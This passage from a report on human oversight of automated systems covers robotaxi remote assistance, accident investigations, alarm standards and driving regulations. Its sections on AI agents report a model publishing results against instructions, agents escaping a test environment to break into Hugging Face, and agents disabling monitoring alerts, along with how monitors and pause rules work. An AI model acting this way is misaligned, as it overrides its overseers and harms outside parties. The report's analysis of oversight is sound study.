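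The number of requests would show which is closer to the truth, but the companies would not disclose it to Senator Markey's office. To judge safety, outsiders would also need to know how long vehicles wait for an answer, how often the answer is wrong, and how often a vehicle should have asked for help but didn't. Someone would have to review a sample of ordinary trips to find these missed requests, because a log of requests would not include them.

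Latency, the delay while video travels to the operator and a command travels back, matters more when the operator drives the vehicle. At 10 miles per hour, the limit for Tesla's remote staff, a car covers about 4.5 metres each second. A total delay of half a second would add more than 2 metres to the stopping distance, not counting the operator's reaction time. This problem does not arise when an assistant only responds to a request from a stationary car, although other drivers may have to wait behind it.

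### Monitoring long-running AI agents

The company that builds an AI agent may also operate it, monitor it and decide what to publish. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model that could work by itself for very long periods, it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended use of the model while it added new safeguards.

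In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's Slack workspace, but the model followed the contest instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Even a prompt response could only limit the damage, because the result stopped being private almost as soon as the model published it.

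The new monitor reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something the user would not approve. If it finds signs that the model is crossing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

The monitor pauses the session without waiting for the user, so a slow response mostly delays the work, provided the pause comes before the harmful step. But the user still has to make the right decision. If most pauses are false alarms, she may start pressing "continue" without reading, much as people do with familiar permission prompts.

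OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. However, the company had developed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so they might do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour. The model also did not always repeat its earlier actions in the replay.

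The severity ratings may depend partly on luck. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, but it timed out before taking effect. The command would be rated minor based on its outcome, but might not be if the rating were based on what it could have done.

After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious breach of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt users less often. Its account does not include the number of pauses, the share that were false alarms, or how long users took to respond. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether fewer interruptions mean fewer false alarms or more misses. OpenAI could check by having people review a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not pause.

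## Accident and incident reports

Operating records can show how often people respond to alerts, but rarely why a particular response failed. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure in detail, sometimes to a hundredth of a second. In the six cases below, the process from anomaly to response failed at different steps, and a remedy for one case would often not have helped in another.

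### No useful alert: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

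| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded |
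| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The operator began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, which is too fast for a response to a sound, so she was probably reacting to what she saw when she looked up. She braked only after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. A bench test that required only detection by the sensors would have recorded a success.

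Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the pause began.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would still have come too late for the operator to stop the car. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 miles per hour, and it covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. To stop in time, the operator would have had to be braking fully by about 1.1 seconds before impact.

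About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken 3 seconds to respond to an alert that the software was disengaging. At that pace, she would have needed an alert about 4.1 seconds before the crash, when the software still classified the woman as a vehicle outside its path. To warn the operator that early, the software would have had to alert her to objects simply because it could not identify them, which would probably have caused many more false alarms.

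Automatic braking looks like a better remedy. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision-avoidance system, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even without driver input, the braking avoided the collision in 17 variations, partly because slowing the car gave the woman time to get out of the way. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour.

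The simulation assumed ideal sensors and did not cover how often the system would brake unnecessarily. The comparison between the warning and the braking is still informative, because an operator who took 3 seconds to respond would have acted after the 2.5-second warning had run out.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. She had been streaming a television show and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to guard against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two to one and rarely checked the camera footage.

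The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Her inattention is an extreme case of reliance, since she behaved as if the car would alert her to anything important. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Too many alarms: Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators had about five hours to respond before the explosion. During that time, liquid was flowing into a vessel and could not get out because a valve was shut.

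The refinery's control system wrongly showed that a valve was open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. The operators were therefore trying to diagnose the plant from false information. Their screens also lacked an overview of the process that might have shown them that more was flowing into a vessel than out of it.

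In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarm count is the figure usually quoted from the investigation, and it appears in HSE's later guidance sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000). If each alarm had needed 30 seconds of attention, the two operators would have taken more than an hour to deal with them all.

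HSE concluded that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The usual signal detection model does not capture this problem well, because many of the alarms in such a flood can be correct and still be useless to the operator, like the nuisance alerts in air traffic control. More accurate sensors would not have reduced the flood much, although an accurate reading from that one valve could have made a great difference.

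A log of responses could be misleading here, as it could be for the AI users who clicked through an alert without noticing anything odd. An operator who silenced all 275 alarms would have a perfect response rate, even if she had understood none of them.

The operators could also have shut the unit down without finding the fault, and HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures. But shutting down a refinery unit is expensive, and operators who believe they are about to solve a problem have a reason to wait. A rule requiring a shutdown if they could not explain the plant's behaviour within a set time would have reduced the pressure to keep the unit running.

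### A wrong identification accepted: the Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Unlike the operators at Milford Haven, who did too little, the crew of a Patriot missile battery erred by acting promptly on a false alert.

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them using software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

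The UK Ministry of Defence described the first case in its accident summary on Tornado ZG710 (2004). The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

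The ministry's investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real missile might have killed them while they waited, and they couldn't know how long it was safe to wait without knowing whether the alert was true. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The crew had little other information. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew relied on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters. Neither a missile nor an aircraft with a faulty transponder would have answered the query, but the crew may have taken the lack of an answer as independent confirmation that the target was a missile.

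The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It counted nine engagements of enemy missiles, compared with 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen. If, for example, the software mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, and one in 20 of those aircraft failed to answer the query, about two of the 41,000 flights would have looked like an attack on both counts.

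These rates are invented, but they show that an alert can be usually correct and still lead to disaster. With nine real missiles and two false identifications, the predictive value would have been 82%, far higher than for most detectors of rare events. In a laboratory, an operator who always acted on such alerts would score very well.

The board found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, in which people could not examine each target. In a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, the board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. How readily operators should comply with alerts therefore depends on the base rate of real threats, which can change greatly from one war to the next even if the equipment stays the same.

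### A wrong answer: Austin, 2026

In the school bus case mentioned earlier, the software noticed a difficult situation, stopped, and asked a person, who gave the wrong answer.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

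Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped as a precaution, so the assistant had plenty of time. Waiting another minute would have done almost no harm because the car had no passengers. A faster assistant or an earlier alert would not have helped. A test that measured only whether assistants answered requests promptly could have counted this response as a success.

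The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The video may have been unclear, or the assistant may have misread the question, inferred the answer from passing traffic, or answered out of habit. Each cause would need a different remedy, since clearer video, for example, would not stop an assistant from answering out of habit.

A wrong "No" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. One possible safeguard is to have a second assistant confirm a "No" before the car acts on it. If each assistant wrongly answered "No" in 1% of such cases, and their errors were independent, both would do so in one case in 10,000. Two people looking at the same poor video would not make independent errors, so the gain would be smaller. The car could also give more weight to its own evidence, which had correctly made it stop.

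The previous month, Waymo had told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after its cars had passed school buses. Software alone had not solved the problem, and the Austin school district reported another incident on 14 January, two days after this one.

These findings may change, because the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it released its account on 3 March 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

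### Too many requests at once: San Francisco, 2025

A remote assistant can also fail by not answering a car in time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described its cars' response in a filing with the California regulator.

The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. On an ordinary day the answer usually comes promptly, but during the blackout many cars reached dark lights and sent requests at about the same time.

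| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights went dark, with no notable problems for Waymo's cars |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park or recall its cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

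The San Francisco County Transportation Authority summarised a public hearing on the blackout in March 2026. It reported at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stoppages rather than vehicles. Only 829 cars were in the area, so they averaged about two stoppages each.

The number of stoppages also differs from the number of unanswered requests. Waymo points out that it includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. It excludes waits under two minutes, and a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

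At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city also had trouble reaching Waymo, so people on the street who could see the problem had to wait for the company too. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency workers, and one response to the city took almost an hour.

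A problem that affects many cars at once can quickly overwhelm the team assisting them. If all 829 cars had been on the road together and each had asked for help every five minutes, with each answer taking 30 seconds, the requests would have kept roughly 83 assistants constantly busy, more than the 70 or so that Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet in February.

The fallback made matters worse because a car that gets no answer stays where it is, which is safe in a parking space but not in the middle of a junction. Besanson proposed that an AI agent's purchase should not go ahead if nobody reviews it in time, but that fallback would delay an order. Here, the stopped cars blocked the road, and hundreds could do so at once.

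No single request was unusual, so the anomaly was visible only in the total. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the surge to suspend the service. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should shorten that time. The company can now also mark an area as having a blackout, so that its cars there send fewer requests. This second change probably matters more, because one decision can replace hundreds of nearly identical answers.

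### An alert that did not stop the work: OpenAI, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network on 27 June. Staff investigated and traced it to the test. The on-call responders then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later, between 11 and 13 July.

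The detector worked on 27 June, and responders read the alert and traced its source to a cybersecurity test, but they misjudged what the activity meant. Knowing the source may have reassured them, since agents in such a test are supposed to look for weaknesses. This is a guess, as OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons.

The alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, six days after the break-in ended. Responders began stopping the test runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents extended their access to OpenAI's own systems. All of the agents' further steps in OpenAI's timeline for that day happened between 14:43 and 17:34, so a pause within two and a half hours of the alert would have come before them.

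OpenAI also had a monitor that examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but it was not running on these tests. The company found that the version it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Like the replay tests described earlier, this is not an independent test of the monitor. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour. The finding also covers only the page, not how staff would have responded to it. Staff who had already seen one alert and let the test continue might have done the same again.

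OpenAI's new rule deals with that decision. When a severe alert pages the responders, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before this rule, the activity continued unless someone made the case for stopping it.

Responders had confirmed that the activity behind the 27 June alert was real, so the rule would probably have stopped the test if OpenAI had rated the alert severe enough for the rule to apply. On 19 July, a pause after 30 minutes would have come about five hours before responders began stopping the runs.

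The 30-minute target for a pause starts when the responder is paged. OpenAI separately aims to send that page within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone met their targets, and an agent can do a lot in that time. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page, for example because the responder is asleep or overloaded.

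The rule will also stop some harmless work. If responders got 50 severe but false alerts a month and could clear 80% of them in 30 minutes, they would pause 10 experiments unnecessarily. Those pauses might do little harm, but they could tempt people to declare alerts false too readily or to give fewer of them the highest severity. OpenAI would need to audit the dismissed alerts to find out whether this was happening.

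A monitor may also fail if the agents can tamper with it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, according to Ghaffary (2026) in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

### Hindsight

Readers of an accident report already know the outcome, which makes the important alert look more obvious than it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described the alert of 27 June as one of several signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a shorter account published the same day it wrote "should have".

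To judge the responders fairly, outsiders would need to know how many similar alerts they handled, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose the responders investigated 200 such alerts in a year, let the work continue each time, and were right in 199 cases. In a report about the break-in, the one wrong decision would look careless, although someone with the same information might well have made it too. The decision would be harder to defend if they had seen only three such alerts.

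The same problem affects judgements about time. The NTSB could count back from the impact in the Tempe crash, but the operator did not know an impact was coming. The Patriot crew had a minute by one calculation and longer by another, and could not have known which applied.

Investigators also have to decide where to stop looking for causes. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB put the operator's distraction first and listed Uber's management among the contributing factors. An investigator more interested in design could have started with the software, which discarded the pedestrian's previous movements whenever it reclassified her. Both accounts fit the same data, so a count of causes across accident reports partly reflects what the investigators considered important.

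### Alerts that people handled well

Investigators rarely write reports about alerts that led to a correct response. This makes it hard to calculate how much any one factor contributes to accidents.

Suppose operators were using their phones in half of all crashes involving test cars. If they also used their phones on half of ordinary trips, there would be no sign that phones increased the risk. If they used them on only 10% of ordinary trips, the risk of a crash would be nine times as high with a phone as without. The crash reports would be identical in both cases, so investigators could distinguish the two only with a sample of uneventful trips, which Uber's cameras could have provided.

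The six cases cannot show which step of the chain fails most often, because they include only failures that became public. They did so because someone died, a plant exploded, an ambulance got stuck, or another company noticed a break-in. Nobody was hurt in Austin, but the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A wrong answer about an ordinary junction with no camera would probably not have become public.

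The San Francisco figures are a partial exception because the regulator's definition covers every long stoppage, whatever the outcome. Readers can therefore compare the 63 retrievals with the more than 1,500 cases in Waymo's filing in which the car eventually drove on. The filing still does not show how many requests the assistants answered quickly and correctly that day, since the count excludes cars that got an answer within two minutes.

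The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash describes one successful response, which investigators recorded only because the operator crashed 19 minutes later. When the car warned her that its software was disengaging, she took the wheel within 3 seconds, noted the event on a tablet and switched the software back on.

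## Acceptance tests and legal requirements

Regulators have to decide, before any accident happens, what a company must prove about the detector, the alert, the operator and the fallback. Their rules cover these steps very unevenly, and most specify what the machine must do in far more detail than how often a real operator must succeed.

### How a car hands over control

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane at up to 130 km/h. They may do this only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and specifies what must happen after one is issued.

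| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Alert the driver, keep driving, and suspend films and other distractions on its built-in screens |
| By 4 s | Make the alert stronger |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin to stop by itself if the driver has not taken over |
| After stopping | Stay put until the driver moves it manually |

The fallback is an automatic stop, or "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which the car turns on its hazard lights and is normally meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the manoeuvre can begin without the ten-second wait.

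If the need for a handover is known in advance, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. A car that keeps driving at 130 km/h while waiting ten seconds for a response covers 361 metres, then needs about 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². It would have to make the request at least 524 metres before the exit.

If roadworks or missing lane markings come as a surprise, the car must send the takeover request as soon as it detects them. The ten seconds start with the request, so a late detection could leave the driver with less time than that. The car must therefore deal with any danger itself while it waits, including by emergency braking. Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in experiments, but some drivers may still be late.

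The car must also check that the driver is available to respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must send a takeover request. It also looks for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, followed by a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

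Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after showing two of these signs. The car could take 30 seconds to detect the problem, warn for 15 seconds and wait another 10 before it begins stopping. In those 55 seconds it would travel almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. This is acceptable only if the car can still drive safely without help. If it reached roadworks during that time, it would have to send a request immediately and could begin stopping 10 seconds later.

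Drivers in simulators sometimes grab the wheel before they understand the situation. Regulation 157 partly guards against this. When a driver responds to a request to take over by holding the wheel, the car gives them control only if it also detects signs of attention, such as looking at the road or mirrors. A driver can also override the car by steering, but the force required depends partly on whether they seem attentive. These checks can't confirm that a driver who is looking at the road understands the situation, and suspending the built-in screens doesn't stop a driver from using a phone.

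Manufacturers must demonstrate to an independent testing body that the car can detect whether the driver is available, and must justify the signs it uses to do so. But the rules on takeover requests and driver availability set no minimum share of ordinary drivers who must take over safely, so a car could meet every time limit even if many drivers misunderstand its alert.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

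In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

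The forum also approved a parallel set of rules for a second group of countries, including the United States, Canada and China. These rules do not automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of them, or to give notice of why it cannot.

The new rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from systems that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, systems that need a fallback user must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

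According to a meeting report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, these rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a "safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. That evidence could include a takeover experiment with a thousand ordinary drivers or something much weaker, so a great deal will depend on what the assessors accept.

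In April 2026, the European Commission proposed new guidance for assessors on what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which manufacturers would justify the number and choice of test scenarios. The proposal removes references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The right scenarios depend on where and how a system will operate, but testing more scenarios does not replace testing more people, because a test of 50 scenarios with one trained driver would reveal almost nothing about how much drivers differ.

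Governments were already proposing changes in autumn 2026, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council wanted the car to strengthen its warning if the user does not respond as expected, and to take back control if the user is driving unsafely. They also wanted a user to count as "suitably engaged" only if the user is looking at the right places, can reach the controls and has responded appropriately to the handover.

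The same group noted that the text does not clearly define when a handover initiated by the car begins. They proposed that an early notice telling the user to get ready should not count as the start. The choice of starting point could change test results considerably. If a car gives notice 8 seconds before its formal request and the driver acts 2 seconds after the request, the response time is 2 seconds measured from the request and 10 seconds measured from the notice.

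The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), describes the regulations as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Remote assistants

Rules for remote assistants are much less developed. The draft of Regulation 185 refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In October 2026, Britain proposed separating four activities: disabling a system remotely, observing a fleet, giving a vehicle information while it drives itself, and driving it remotely. The GlobalAutoRegs summary also mentions possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and does not get it, as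 happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and one proposed chapter covers remote assistance. The public can comment until July 2027, so this process is unlikely to produce binding federal requirements soon.

According to a regulation on EUR-Lex, EU rules on monitoring driver availability exempt fully automated vehicles. These vehicles have no driver to monitor, but a remote assistant can also be distracted, and testing only the vehicle will not reveal this.

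### Aircraft and ships

Aircraft regulators have long included the operator in their tests, although often as an assumed delay. US guidance on autopilots, as Sherry and Bashatah summarise it, allows a pilot 3 seconds to recognise a failure during climb, cruise or descent, 1 second during an approach, and no delay just before touchdown, when pilots are supposed to be watching closely. Only times shorter than 1 second need formal justification. A manufacturer can therefore use the standard times without showing that ordinary crews achieve them.

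Detect-and-avoid systems warn the remote pilot of a large drone about nearby aircraft. The main US standard, RTCA DO-365, grades the alerts by urgency. A corrective alert normally leaves time to consult air traffic control before manoeuvring, while a warning alert calls for an immediate manoeuvre. Simulations include a model of the pilot's delay, so their results depend on how realistic that model is. Radar records of TCAS alerts show how far real pilots can depart from an assumed response.

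Part 107 of the US aviation rules limits each small-drone pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. A limit on the number of drones is easy to enforce, but the wildfire experiment showed that the number is a crude measure of workload.

The International Maritime Organization scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships for May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. Delegates drafting the code agreed that every ship should have a human master, possibly on shore, with the means to intervene when necessary. To show that this arrangement works, a shipping company would also have to test whether the master can understand a problem and act in time to prevent a collision.

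### Limits on alarms in industrial plants

Plant standards focus more on the operator's total load. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that run industrial plants, gives benchmarks for the number of alarms per operator. In steady operation, fewer than one every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major disturbance, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes. At Milford Haven, the two operators faced alarms at a rate of 250 every ten minutes, or 125 each.

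The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, treat alarm management as a continuing process. A company first writes down its principles for using alarms. It then examines each proposed alarm in a step called rationalisation, recording the possible cause, the consequences of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. If a signal requires no response from the operator, it should not be an alarm. Engineers then design, install and maintain the remaining alarms, monitor how they perform, control changes to them and audit the process.

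Rationalisation comes close to calculating a time budget for every alarm. But engineers may estimate the response time at a desk, one alarm at a time, although the operator could be dealing with several at once. The benchmarks also measure only the number of alarms. A plant could meet them by removing useful alarms, and ten alarms in ten minutes may be too many if each takes five minutes to diagnose.

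### AI systems and weapons

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation, disregard the system's output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

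Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article does not specify a detection rate, a response time or how many operators to test. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps.

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand, but sets no general pass mark for operators' decisions. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from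 this review, but not from the testing requirements. Their operators have the least time to notice a mistake, as the Patriot crews found.

### Requiring oversight without showing that it works

A critic could object that these rules permit supervision that does not work. A trained employee with a screen, a stop button and the authority to press it may still miss most errors, as people did in several experiments with AI agents. Requiring supervision could also do harm if it leads a company to use a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous, or if the employee takes the blame for failures she could not realistically have prevented.

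One defense of these duties is that they are necessary, even if not sufficient. Nobody can stop a system that has no stop control, and an employee without authority may hesitate to use one. This justifies the duties, but meeting them does not entitle the company to count the employee as an effective safeguard.

Regulators also have good reason to avoid universal pass marks, because a five-second response may be easily fast enough for one system and far too slow for another. They could instead require each company to set a limit based on its own time budget and test whether operators meet it, for example through a safety case under Regulation 185.

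Monitoring vehicles in service will probably expose common problems that tests miss, such as drivers who respond slowly to routine requests. Defenders of the UN approach can point to this benefit, but monitoring may reveal rare failures only after somebody has been hurt. It therefore works better as a supplement to testing operators beforehand than as a replacement.

### Choosing the scenarios

A company that wants to test its operators first has to choose the situations. Bolton, Göknur and Bass (2013), in *Framework to Support Scenario Development for Human-Centered Alerting System Evaluation*, offer a five-step method. For the delivery drone, it could work as follows:

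1. List everyone and everything that affects the outcome or has a stake in it, including the operator, the battery monitor, the weather and people on the ground.
2. Write out the sequence to test, from the failing cell to the landing.
3. Find what could change each step, such as how fast the battery drains or how many other drones need attention. These become the conditions to vary.
4. Turn the goals of the people involved into measurements. People on the ground want the drone to land away from them, so testers should record where it lands as well as when.
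5. Go back over the earlier steps and correct any inconsistencies.

Bolton and colleagues tried the method on a NASA prototype that warns pilots of conflicts with other aircraft. It normally gives its first alert 8 minutes ahead, and more urgent ones at 5 minutes and 1 minute. They simulated late detection by starting some scenarios only 7, 5, 3 or 2 minutes before the aircraft would meet. A software pilot then responded after one of six delays. There were 288 theoretical combinations of conditions, but only 62 made sense. For example, a pilot cannot wait for a second, more urgent alert if the scenario is too short to produce one.

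| When the software pilot responded | Scenarios in which the aircraft came too close |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds after the first alert | 2 minutes only |
| Shortly before or after the alert first became more urgent | 2, 3 and 5 minutes |
| Later than that | All |

A pilot who responded promptly could make up for a detector that was several minutes late, and a slower pilot had enough time if the alert came early, so testing only prompt pilots or only early alerts would have missed most of the failures. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that real pilots might behave differently from the software pilot. They also chose the delays, so the study cannot show how often each one would occur.

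### Simulating the time an operator needs

Sherry and Bashatah suggest using simulation to check a design against their limit of 0.1% late responses. For each hazard, engineers work out the shortest, most likely and longest time available. They then divide the operator's procedure into steps and give each step a range of possible times. A step gets a short time if a clear label in plain view prompts it, and a longer one if its cue is ambiguous, lost in clutter or out of sight, or if the operator has to remember the step without a cue. The times also depend on how often operators perform the step.

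A computer then runs the procedure many times, drawing different times from these ranges, and counts the late runs. Suppose an operator lands a failing drone in time whenever the battery reading is on her main screen. In the other 1% of cases, she has to look for it on a second screen and lands the drone too late. The failure rate is then 1%, ten times the limit.

Engineers can use this method before they build the system, and can see which step causes the delay. Sherry and Bashatah also tried using Claude, an AI model, to turn a car's user manual into a list of steps. The steps lacked their triggers, so a driver might read that she must "take over immediately" without learning when. Finding these missing triggers is useful even without a simulation.

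Running the simulation a million times removes most of the random error, but the result will still be inaccurate if the assumed times are wrong. As with the log-normal model, the estimate will be too low if it leaves out operators who never respond. Real crash data can leave them out too. Of the 48 crashes that Sherry and Bashatah examined, 13 had no usable data, in some cases because the operator never intervened.

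### How many successful trials are enough?

Suppose a regulator will approve a car only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of takeovers fail. A takeover fails if the driver does not respond within ten seconds, or takes control and then leaves the lane or hits something. The manufacturer tests 300 ordinary drivers once each, and no takeover fails.

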